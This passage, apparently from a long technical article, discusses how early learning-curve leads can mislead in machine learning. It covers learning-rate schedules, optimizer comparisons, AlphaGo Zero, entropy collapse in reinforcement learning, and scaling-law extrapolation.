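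It's debatable how much of this success comes from learning *speed*. Ru and colleagues tried adding up losses over windows of different lengths, and the best window was always the most recent pass through the data. That is close to measuring the current level. Speed and current level are nearly equivalent for networks that start from about the same loss and train for the same time, since whichever has the lower loss now has improved faster on average. The earlier losses do carry some extra information, though. A version that included them at slightly reduced weight did better, especially early in training.

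Ru and colleagues also compared candidates only under identical training settings. They didn't test whether the sum can be used to choose between learning rates, for example, and a setting that changes the shape of the curve could easily make the sum misleading. The sum becomes less useful late in training, because once networks start to memorise their training examples, their losses all approach zero. Accuracy on held-back data is then the better predictor.

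### When the early leader loses

All these methods have trouble when learning curves cross. The classic theoretical model of crossing comes from a 2001 paper by Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan, which compares two simple classifiers. Suppose both must learn to recognise junk mail from the words in a message. *Naive Bayes* estimates separately how often each word occurs in junk and in ordinary mail, then combines the estimates as if words occurred independently. *Logistic regression* gives every word a weight and adjusts all the weights together until they fit the examples.

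Naive Bayes learns quickly because each of its estimates is a simple frequency. In Ng and Jordan's analysis, the number of examples it needs to get close to its best performance grows with the logarithm of the number of words, while for logistic regression it grows in proportion to the number of words. Going from 20 words to 1,000 therefore multiplies the examples needed by about 2.3 for naive Bayes and by 50 for logistic regression.

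Naive Bayes learns fast because it assumes that words occur independently, but this assumption also limits its accuracy. If "free" and "offer" usually appear together, naive Bayes counts one clue twice, however much mail it trains on. Logistic regression can learn to give each word less weight. Both methods add up weighted clues, and in Ng and Jordan's analysis logistic regression eventually finds the best weights, so its final accuracy is at least as high. If the words really are independent, both methods reach the same final accuracy and logistic regression never overtakes naive Bayes. Otherwise, logistic regression can be less accurate at first and still overtake it.

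The result about ceilings is an idealisation, because in practice logistic regression minimises a convenient substitute for the number of mistakes. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) describes artificial problems on which every linear classifier trained with a common type of substitute ends up misclassifying almost every example.

Real learning curves can be irregular. Yan and colleagues' database, LCDB 1.1, contains curves for 28 learners on up to 265 datasets, starting at 16 training examples and increasing the number by about 9% at a time. Yan and colleagues call a curve well-behaved if it never gets worse with more data and shows diminishing returns throughout. On the 72 most carefully selected datasets, about 14% of curves significantly violated at least one of these conditions, compared with 8% in the previous version of the database, which had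 fewer points per curve. Some of these violations may be false alarms, since the test's false-alarm rate can be as high as 5%.

A few learners produce most of the ill-behaved curves. Across all 265 datasets, 58% of the curves of one type of support vector machine were ill-behaved, compared with 1.5% for decision trees.

The 14% doesn't measure how often early leaders lose, because two well-behaved curves can cross, as those of the invented learners A and B did, and an ill-behaved curve can stay ahead throughout. To measure overtaking, Yan and colleagues built a separate matrix covering every pair of learners. For each pair, they calculated how often the first learner leads at 16 examples and how often it leads there but finishes behind. They then divided the second figure by the first to get the share of early leads that are lost. For example, a learner that led early on 60% of datasets,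 and lost that lead on 15% of all datasets, would have lost a quarter of its early leads.

Yan and colleagues then picked five learners whose curves rarely cross and five whose curves often do, and ran successive halving on each group. In the first group, the method almost always chose the best learner or the runner-up. In the second, when elimination started at 16 examples, it missed both in about 80% of cases, which is worse than the 60% expected from choosing one of the five at random. Starting at 59 examples made the difference between the groups much smaller. Because they chose the second group for its frequent crossings, the 80% figure illustrates how badly the method can fail rather than its typical failure rate.

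The failure also doesn't carry over directly to the training runs discussed earlier. In LCDB 1.1, experience means the number of examples available, so a learner at the 16-example point has only those 16 to learn from. Experience in a training run means steps, and a network that has taken only a few still has the whole dataset available. Naive Bayes loses its lead because more data exposes a false assumption, whereas curves over training steps can cross on a fixed dataset, often because of the training algorithm's settings.

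## Methods that start fast and finish lower

Lowering the learning rate during training usually cuts the loss within a few steps, but a run that lowers it too early can end with a much higher loss than one that lowers it later. The choice of what a learner imitates or which examples it practises on can also speed up early progress and worsen the final result. In each case, the fast start itself may cause the poor finish, or some other choice may cause both.

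### Lowering the learning rate too soon

Training a network is like descending a long, narrow valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor, where height is the loss. Each training step moves the network's weights only roughly downhill, because the algorithm makes a noisy estimate of the direction from a small batch of examples. With a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the walls while moving steadily along the floor. With a low one, the bouncing dies down and the loss drops, but the weights barely move along the floor.

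In an invented example, the loss starts at 20, with 10 from the valley's walls and 10 from the distance left along its floor. A high learning rate shrinks the floor part by 2% per step but leaves the wall part at 10, because noise adds back whatever each step removes. A learning rate one tenth as high brings the wall part below 1 within 20 steps but shrinks the floor part by only 0.2% per step.

| Step | Loss with the low rate throughout | Loss with the high rate until step 200, then the low rate |
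|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| 200 | 7.2 | 10.2 |
| 220 | 7.0 | 0.8 |

The second run is behind at every measurement up to step 200 and overtakes the first run at step 202. A program that compared the runs at step 100 would have discarded the better one.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, named this problem and analysed a version with 1,000 directions instead of two. They compared three ways of setting the learning rate and momentum, a related setting, over 250 steps. A greedy schedule, which set both at each step to minimise the loss one step ahead, ended with a loss of 63.86. The best constant values ended at 42.19. A schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 ended at 4.25, after keeping the learning rate high for about 50 steps.

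Wu and colleagues show that the greedy schedule is optimal if the steps contain no noise, or if all directions are equally steep and equally noisy. It can be suboptimal only when there are both noise and uneven slopes, as in most neural network training.

The same pattern appeared in a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Schedules chosen for their results after 100 steps did better at first, but by step 20,000 their training loss was more than a thousand times that of a schedule chosen for its results at step 20,000. The difference in the share of digits misread was smaller.

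In the valley model, the early drop in loss does no lasting harm. An engineer who noticed that the learning rate had been lowered too early could raise it again, and the weights would resume moving along the valley floor. Even without that correction, the first run in the table would eventually reach a loss of about 0.5. The mistake delays the run without changing the lowest loss it could reach, but real runs end when the compute runs out. Lowering the learning rate early therefore causes both the fast start and the poor finish.

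### Optimizers that lead before the end

The same effect distorts comparisons between optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights after each batch. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and several newer ones were claimed to train twice as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They found that loss curves could cross several times while the learning rate was falling, so a comparison partway through training could give the wrong winner. Changing the weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights towards zero, could also make the loss fall faster early and level off higher.

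The best optimizer also depended on how much text the model would process. Muon, which adjusts each layer's weights together as a matrix instead of one by one, was best with between 20 and 80 word fragments per weight. Soap and Kron, which also work on whole matrices, overtook it at about 160. Each run was finished and had its own learning-rate schedule, so a badly timed cut can't explain the change in ranking. Wen and colleagues conjecture that Soap and Kron benefit more from long training because they adapt better to differences between directions.

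Much of the claimed advantage over AdamW came from comparisons with a badly tuned version of it. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training of a small model up to twice as fast. A well-tuned AdamW needed at most 1.4 times as much text as any other optimizer to reach the same loss. For the matrix-based optimizers, this ratio fell from between 1.3 and 1.4 on the smallest models to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. These optimizers also need up to 10% more calculation per step, which would leave little of that advantage in practice. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon's average score on ten language tests was 66.98, compared with 67.15 for AdamW.

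Other researchers dispute this shrinkage. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay as a network grows. With those rules, Muon, Soap and a third matrix-based optimizer, Shampoo, kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly vanished. Small tuning errors matter because loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in the compute needed.

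Wen and colleagues also adjusted the settings for size, but at 1.2 billion weights they checked their adjustments against a full search only for AdamW. So the speed-up they measured could have shrunk partly because the other optimizers were tuned less well. In both studies, though, the best matrix-based optimizers learned faster than AdamW and finished with a lower loss at every size tested. Wen and colleagues' fitted formula predicts that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion weights, but they didn't train a model that large.

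### Learning Go from human games

DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had started by imitating human players. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a second network with the same architecture to predict human experts' moves.

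AlphaGo Zero's network suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore many continuations, and usually finds a stronger move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner of the finished game. A stronger network makes the next search stronger, so the program keeps producing better examples to learn from.

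The network trained on human games played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours of a run that lasted about three days. Even after it had become the weaker player, the human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves. It was still doing well at what it had been trained to do, which was to match human moves rather than to win.

Imitation gave the network a fast start because it had experts' good moves to copy from the first day of training, whereas self-play begins with random moves. Training the network to copy experts also limited it later, since nothing rewarded a move that was better than the expert's. The early lead itself didn't cause the low finish, and the network might have kept improving if Silver and colleagues had switched it to self-play.

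AlphaGo Master comes close to testing whether starting from human games limits how good a program becomes. It learned from human games first, then trained by self-play with the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero. It beat top human professionals 60–0, so starting from human games hadn't confined it to human level. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. But AlphaGo Master also used input features that people had designed by hand, so we can't tell from the match how much of the gap came from the human games.

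AlphaGo Zero learned faster than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and also finished higher. AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months, but AlphaGo Zero outperformed it after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 in a match after 72 hours. Whether AlphaGo Zero counts as a slow starter therefore depends on which program it is compared with.

### How far the bitter lesson reaches

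Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that the history of AI repeats this pattern on a larger scale. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which improves quickly and then levels off. A more general method that can use much more computation eventually overtakes it. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat those that relied on human understanding of the game.

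The explanation depends on computation getting cheaper. Sutton concedes that if available computation were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. Researchers who expect a result within a few years treat computation as nearly constant, so they choose the method that works best now. The general method wins because more computation becomes available, and it may have no advantage at the old level.

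Sutton's examples support the claim that, in several important fields, methods with built-in knowledge did well early and were later overtaken by general methods. They don't show how often this happens, because his essay lists cases where general methods won and doesn't count those where built-in knowledge kept helping. Sutton also says that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", although in practice researchers' time and commitments tend to go to one or the other.

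AlphaGo Zero shows that built-in knowledge doesn't have to limit how good a learner becomes. Its designers gave it the rules of Go, an input laid out like the board, and the fact that a position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected. Because of that last fact, the program doesn't have to learn the same position eight times, and because the fact is exactly true, it rules out no good moves. Similarly, the assumption in naive Bayes that words are independent reduces accuracy only if it is false.

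Learning from human examples is also different from writing human knowledge into a program by hand. A language model that trains on billions of pages of human text uses a general method and a great deal of computation. Developers of reasoning models commonly then train such a model on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, so it can still move beyond imitation. The bitter lesson applies much better to human knowledge that permanently restricts a program than to human examples that only give it a start.

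### When a model stops trying alternatives

Reinforcement learning has its own way of levelling off early. Researchers call the probabilities from which a language model picks each word fragment its policy, and measure how spread out they are by their entropy:

H = −Σ p · ln p

where p is the probability of each possible next fragment, and the result is averaged over the positions in the model's answers. If two fragments are equally likely, H is 0.69. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, it is 0.33. If the model is certain, it is zero.

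Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights on mathematics and programming problems. Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run while the scores rose. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 76% of the total gain in performance and 73% of the total fall in entropy. The team found that a simple formula linked the two:

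R = −a · e^H + b

where R is the share of test problems solved, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and set of training problems. When entropy reaches zero, e^H equals 1 and performance reaches its ceiling, b − a. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, a model with an entropy of 1 solves 26% of problems, one with an entropy of 0.5 solves 47%, and the ceiling is 60%.

This makes the ceiling easier to estimate early than it would be from the scores alone. Entropy is a second measurement, and it indicates how much of the climb is left. For a family of models called Qwen2.5, Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps and predicted performance 200 steps later. The typical error was 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. (Khatri and colleagues' ceilings, by contrast, come from fitting the curve of scores against compute.)

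Entropy falls because training raises the probability of choices that led to above-average answers. If the model already favoured those choices, its probabilities become more concentrated. If an unlikely choice is rewarded, the probabilities spread out, but this didn't happen often enough in Cui and colleagues' runs to reverse the decline.

Concentration then makes further learning harder. The training algorithm compares eight answers to the same problem, and it has nothing to learn from if all eight are right or all eight are wrong. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, 57% of these groups will contain at least one correct answer, but if it solves the problem one time in a thousand, fewer than 1% will. A model that has almost stopped trying the right approach will therefore seldom produce the correct answers that would reinforce it. Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which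 a network becomes worse at learning new things even when it gets useful examples.

Cui and colleagues propose two remedies, both aimed at the fragments that contribute most to the fall in entropy. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of them out of the update. KL-Cov penalises the model for changing its probabilities too much on the most extreme ones. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for a reinforcement learning library, gives the average scores on seven mathematics tests:

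| Model | Standard training | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 38.6 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 45.8 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

Of the mechanisms in this section, this one comes closest to speed itself causing the lower finish, because the updates that raise the score also use up the alternatives. But the remedies don't require slow learning. According to verl's documentation, the model trained with KL-Cov consistently scored above the standard one on the test problems. The harm seems to come from where the algorithm concentrates probability, and an engineer can change that without giving up the early gains. The ceiling b − a applies only if nobody intervenes, and Cui and colleagues say the formula may not be universal.

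Later experiments suggest that entropy alone is a poor guide. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion weights, and the methods' final ranking doesn't follow their entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early, but its 7-billion-weight model still solved 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 77% for the best method. The remedies had the highest average scores across five tests, with Clip-Cov first among the smaller models and KL-Cov first among the larger ones. But during training, the larger Clip-Cov model's score on the standard set fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit.

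Too much entropy can also be harmful. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes runs in which a common remedy prevented entropy from collapsing, but performance later stalled because the model's choices had become so random that the training signal weakened. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to experiments in which reducing entropy improved performance, and raises the question of whether entropy affects performance directly. Cui and colleagues' formula fits their own runs well, but these later results make it hard to treat low entropy as the general cause of low final performance.

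### High scores before reinforcement learning

Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model. Different teams may handle the two stages, and the first team passes on the model with the highest test score. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether that model also does best after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion weights and scored them on seven sets of mathematics problems.

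Higher scores after fine-tuning often didn't lead to higher scores after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues found that models trained on the same worked solutions eight times scored higher after fine-tuning than models trained on them twice, but lower after reinforcement learning. Models trained on the shortest solutions also improved faster during fine-tuning than models trained on a random selection, but ended up significantly worse. The researchers explain that the short solutions were quick to learn because they were closer to what the model would have written anyway, and so contained less that was new.

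Some repetition did help. In most of the experiments, going through half of the examples twice gave better results than going through all of them once, both before and after reinforcement learning. Beyond some point, though, more repetition kept raising the intermediate score without improving the score after reinforcement learning.

The intermediate score measures how often a model's answer is right on a single attempt, but reinforcement learning can also build on solutions that the model finds only occasionally. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem on 40% of attempts. The first scores higher, 50% against 40%. But it never produces a correct answer for the algorithm to reward on half of the problems, whereas the second can improve on all of them.

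Kang and colleagues therefore tried using the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts as a predictor, which is 50% for the first model and almost 100% for the second. They also tried the loss on worked solutions kept out of training, which rises when a model starts to memorise its training examples. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the result after reinforcement learning, for models trained with different numbers of examples and repetitions.

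| Prediction based on | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Mistral NeMo, 12 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a single attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Loss on held-back solutions | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| At least one correct answer in 64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Under the same assumption as before, a correlation of 0.75 means ranking a random pair of models correctly about 78% of the time, and 0.95 means about 90%. The ordinary score is therefore reasonable for identifying promising models but poor for choosing among the best. The alternative measures need more work, since making 64 attempts at every problem takes a lot of computation. Kang and colleagues also tested them only on mathematics and with one reinforcement learning algorithm.

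Here too, the choice of examples and how often to repeat them causes both the fast start and the lower finish. The early score is misleading because the next stage rewards something the score doesn't measure. Early results within the reinforcement learning stage may also be misleading. Kang and colleagues cite work by Zihan Liu and colleagues in which the model that improved fastest at first didn't necessarily finish highest, so stopping the slower runs is risky.

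Preparation can greatly improve final performance even when it produces no measurable skill at first. In *ZERITH V2.5*, Han, Ruby and colleagues (2026) started with a network that could already generate video and trained it to control a simulated robot arm. One version learned to predict video and choose actions together for 30,000 updates. The other spent the first 3,000 of its 30,000 updates only on predicting video of the tasks, so at that point it could not yet control the arm. Both used the same demonstrations, but the second version finished 18 to 19 percentage points higher on a test of varied manipulation tasks. The first version still had not matched that result after 50,000 updates.

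## Extrapolating from small training runs to large ones

The largest training runs cost too much to repeat, so developers can't start a hundred of them and drop the worst. Instead, they train small models to completion and use the results to predict how a large one will perform before training it. Because the early evidence comes from different learners than the one being predicted, this works only if performance changes regularly with size. It often does in pretraining, but the evidence for reinforcement learning is newer and more mixed.

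### The formula for pretraining loss

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data or compute. The most widely used one for pretraining is

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments the model has processed. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited size and text, because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of having finite text. Researchers estimate E, a, b and the two exponents from finished runs.

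According to this formula, a model of a given size can never get below a loss of E + a/N^α, however long it trains. This limit is higher for smaller models, but they get through more text for the same compute. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) describes smaller models' losses as dropping faster early on but settling higher.

An invented example shows the crossing. Let E = 1.7, a = 400, b = 982 and α = β = 0.3. The small model has 100 million weights and the large one a billion. One unit of compute trains the small model on 2 billion word fragments, or the large one on 200 million.

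| Compute | Loss of the small model | Loss of the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.88 | 5.67 |
| 10 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| 100 | 3.69 | 3.30 |
| 1,000 | 3.49 | 2.90 |
| without limit | 3.29 | 2.50 |

The curves cross only because the horizontal axis shows compute. When the two models have trained on the same amount of text, the large one is always ahead by 0.79, and both improve equally fast. Which model counts as the fast learner therefore depends on whether experience is measured in compute or in text.

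The formula is wrong at the beginning of training. It gives an infinite loss for an untrained model, but such a model would do about as well as guessing evenly among all the fragments in its vocabulary. Bryant and Liu also note that the formula treats new and repeated text the same, and that it implies a larger model is always better, although a model that is too large for its data can memorise the examples and do worse on new ones.

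Their replacement formula caps the loss at the level of uninformed guessing and adds a term for memorisation. It had a lower typical error than all five other formulas in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests. It implies that when data is limited, there is a best network size, and larger networks do worse even with unlimited training. When Bryant and Liu trained networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 weights.

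### How large a model, and how much text?

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between a larger model and more text. Minimising the loss under that constraint gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

where C is compute and ∝ means "grows in proportion to". If the exponents are equal, a hundredfold increase in compute should go into a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. If α is half of β, the model should be 22 times as large, with only 4.6 times as much text. A modest error in the exponents therefore leads to quite different large models.

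The two most influential studies disagreed on how fast model size should grow relative to data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that model size should grow much faster. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate, with about 20 word fragments per weight. Lourie, Cho and colleagues recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that the first recommendation left early language models undertrained, meaning they were too large for the amount of text they processed.

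In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the discrepancy to differences in method, including whether researchers counted the weights in the embedding (the table that turns word fragments into numbers), how long they spent raising the learning rate at the start of training, and whether they tuned the settings separately for each model size. All of these affect small models most. For example, a fixed period of raising the learning rate takes up a larger share of a short run than of a long one. If the small models look worse than they should, the fitted line is too steep, and the error grows as the line is extended to larger models.

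### How small can the small models be?

Lourie and colleagues argue that such failures come from poor tuning, although many researchers have concluded from them that models with fewer than about 100 million weights are useless for this purpose. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights, used models with 67 and 134 million to check their method, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. At each size, they trained models with random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, batch size and weight decay.

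Finding a scaling law depended on the number of combinations tried at each model size. With 4, no law was visible, and with 16, there was too much noise to estimate one. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly. With 256, it accurately predicted the losses of the larger models. Small runs take relatively little compute, and the smallest models train in under an hour on a single graphics processor. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

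Small models need so many attempts because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random combinations therefore have a 28% chance of including one that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one, so luck largely determines how good each small model looks after so few attempts.

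Other choices mattered less. Lourie and colleagues counted weights in six different ways, and each count gave a reasonable law. This suggests that counting is a minor problem once the tuning is good, which is consistent with Porian's diagnosis because that also included tuning. The largest refinement was lowering the learning rate at the end of each run, which cut the squared error on the test model by 98%. Without it, the law was imprecise but still recognisable.

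Even a well-tuned law can be unreliable far beyond the sizes it was fitted to. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The laws' predictions agreed near those sizes but diverged at larger ones, because their estimates of the irreducible loss E varied widely. At small sizes the other two terms are large, so the runs provide little information about E, but at large sizes E makes up most of the predicted loss. Estimating a logistic curve's ceiling from its first few points is difficult for the same reason.

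The difficulty also affects comparisons, as Lourie and colleagues show in a case study of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Its normalisation layers rescale the signals passing through the network, and they can go before or after each main block of calculation. Researchers took nearly three years to settle on putting them before. Lourie and colleagues trained both versions at 4, 34 and 134 million weights. The "before" version was easier to tune and did better over the range they tested.

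Beyond that range, the predicted winner depends on whether both versions are assumed to have the same irreducible loss. If they are, "before" stays ahead, but if each has its own, the fitted curves eventually cross and "after" wins. Lourie and colleagues favour "before", partly because the laws are most reliable near the data. Their choice agrees with current practice, but they knew the accepted answer in advance, so this isn't a blind test of the method.

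### When whole learning curves coincide

The scaling law uses only the final loss of each run. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that the whole learning curve can be predictable across sizes. They rescaled each curve so that models of different sizes could be compared:

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E)

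Here x is the fraction of the planned training that is complete. The numerator is the loss above the irreducible level at x, and the denominator is the same quantity at the end of training, where x = 1. For models with roughly 10 to 80 million weights, trained on images or chess games, the rescaled curves nearly coincided, a result the researchers call scaling collapse.

The two invented models behave in the same way. Their best training lengths are 2 billion and 20 billion word fragments, or 20 per weight. The small model's loss is 4.77 above the irreducible level, E, after a tenth of its training and 3.18 above it at the end. The large model's loss falls from 2.39 above E to 1.60 above it between the same two points. For both models, the loss above E after a tenth of the training is 1.5 times its final value. When each model gets the best amount of text for its size, the size term and the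 text term stay in a fixed ratio, so dividing by the final value removes the effect of size.

When the learning rate fell during training, the rescaled curves for different model sizes agreed more closely late in the run than repeated runs of one size did before rescaling. This is because a run that is slightly unlucky late in training also tends to finish slightly worse, so dividing by its own final loss cancels much of the bad luck. Qiu and colleagues also found that scaling the learning rate incorrectly separated the curves, even at sizes where the final losses were virtually identical.

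*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same regularity in language models with up to 3.9 billion weights. Three things had to match across sizes: the amount of text per weight, the learning-rate schedule, and the optimizer's timescale, which is roughly the share of the run over which it averages its updates. Published curves for Meta's Llama 2 models, which varied in text per weight and timescale, don't coincide.

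A small finished run can serve as a reference for a large unfinished one. Bergsma and colleagues were training a model with 1.8 billion weights and noticed that its loss was rising only after 90% of the training was done. They compared its loss curve with that of a 500-million-weight model and found that the problem had begun at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different set of machines. They traced it to a numerical fault in the software, which they fixed before resuming from an earlier point.

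The engineer can also use the reference curve to choose settings. They train each candidate for part of the run, find the final loss that best aligns its partial curve with the reference, and pick the candidate with the lowest predicted loss. When Bergsma and colleagues tuned the weight decay this way, they needed 30% of training to find a setting about as good as the best one for a model with 1.7 billion weights, and 10% for a model with 3.3 billion. Picking the candidate with the lowest loss at the time worked early on for the larger model but failed for the smaller one.

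The researchers could also prevent some learning curves from crossing. When they compared batch sizes with the weight decay fixed, the early leader was later overtaken because changing the batch size also changed the optimizer's timescale. When they adjusted the weight decay to keep the timescale constant, the curves stayed in the same order throughout.

### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

Scaling collapse predicts the result at the end of a planned run, which may be well short of the model's ceiling. Khatri and colleagues tried to estimate the ceiling for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, in a project that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They fitted their S-shaped curve from the first section, which has a ceiling A, a steepness B and a midpoint C_mid, the compute at which the model has made half of its total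 gain. Every 100 steps, they measured the share of problems the model solved, using 1,000 problems held back from training and 16 answers to each.

To estimate the ceiling reliably, the team left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run out of their fits. This excludes what an observer would call the fast start, when performance rises quickly and almost linearly before following a different pattern. Less stable recipes may also stall for a while during this period. In the stable runs, including it made little difference.

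The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to the first 50,000 gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half of the run followed the prediction closely. The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the formula. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem, when the fit started at 1,500 hours, and 0.74 when it started at 5,000. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 from both starting points.

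The result is impressive, but the forecast covered a fairly easy stretch. With the team's fitted values (B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The predicted improvement was therefore at most about 3 percentage points. The shorter tests, which extrapolated from 8,000 hours to 16,000, also started after the model had made about 90% of its gain. The tests show that the curve describes the approach to the ceiling well, but they are weaker evidence about forecasts made before the midpoint.

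Several changes made the model slower at first and better in the end:

| Recipe | Ceiling A | Steepness B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, the team's combined recipe | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers allowed | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

With longer answers or larger batches, the model took more than four times as long to make half of its gain, but its estimated ceiling was 0.035 higher, more than the team's margin of 0.02. The larger model had no such tradeoff, since it outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the compute.

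Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers or scale the rewards, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling and barely moved the ceiling itself. But a choice's effect can depend on the recipe and the model. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling of an early recipe and helped Scout, but made little difference to the smaller model under the full recipe. Precision matters here because one program generates the answers and another trains the model, and small differences between the probabilities they calculate can distort the updates.

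### Choosing between two recipes

Two hypothetical training recipes both start with a model that solves 20% of problems. Recipe X has a ceiling of 0.50, a steepness of 1.5 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 0.62, a steepness of 1 and a midpoint of 3,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 2,000 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 4,000 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
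| 6,000 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 16,000 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| without limit | 0.50 | 0.62 |

A developer who picked the leader at 2,000 hours would choose X, and would be right if the budget ended before 6,000 hours. But the developer could see Y catching up before the curves cross, because between 2,000 and 4,000 hours Y gains 7.2 percentage points and X gains 4.5.

The developer still wouldn't know Y's ceiling. A curve with a ceiling of 0.80, a steepness of 0.8 and a midpoint of 6,640 hours stays within 0.003 of Y's curve from 1,500 to 4,000 hours, and measurement noise would easily hide that difference. By 16,000 hours, the two curves are almost 0.05 apart. But both ceilings are well above 0.50, so continuing with Y is a sound decision even if the forecast of its final level is poor.

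### Later tests of the S-shaped curve

Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula that has no ceiling, a straight line in the logarithm of compute. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-weight model, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable. Afterwards, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. The better formula therefore depended on the training problems, and the researchers couldn't tell from the first 200 steps which it would be.

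Forecasts were also less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues had measured performance on problems from the same collection as the training problems, where it is easier to forecast. A forecast that is accurate for those problems may not be accurate for another subject.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same kind of curve to the cumulative share of problems solved. The estimated ceiling was stable, falling by only 1.6% when the last 30% of the data was removed. But it could still be wrong if the formula is wrong, and the paper acknowledges that the true ceiling is unknown.

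Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, arguing that the ceiling can't be identified reliably unless the run is long enough to level off. Most of their runs weren't, so they used the straight line and asked whether pretraining could predict its height and slope. They pretrained models with 5 million to a billion weights on human chess games, trained them on worked examples, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding them only if every move was correct.

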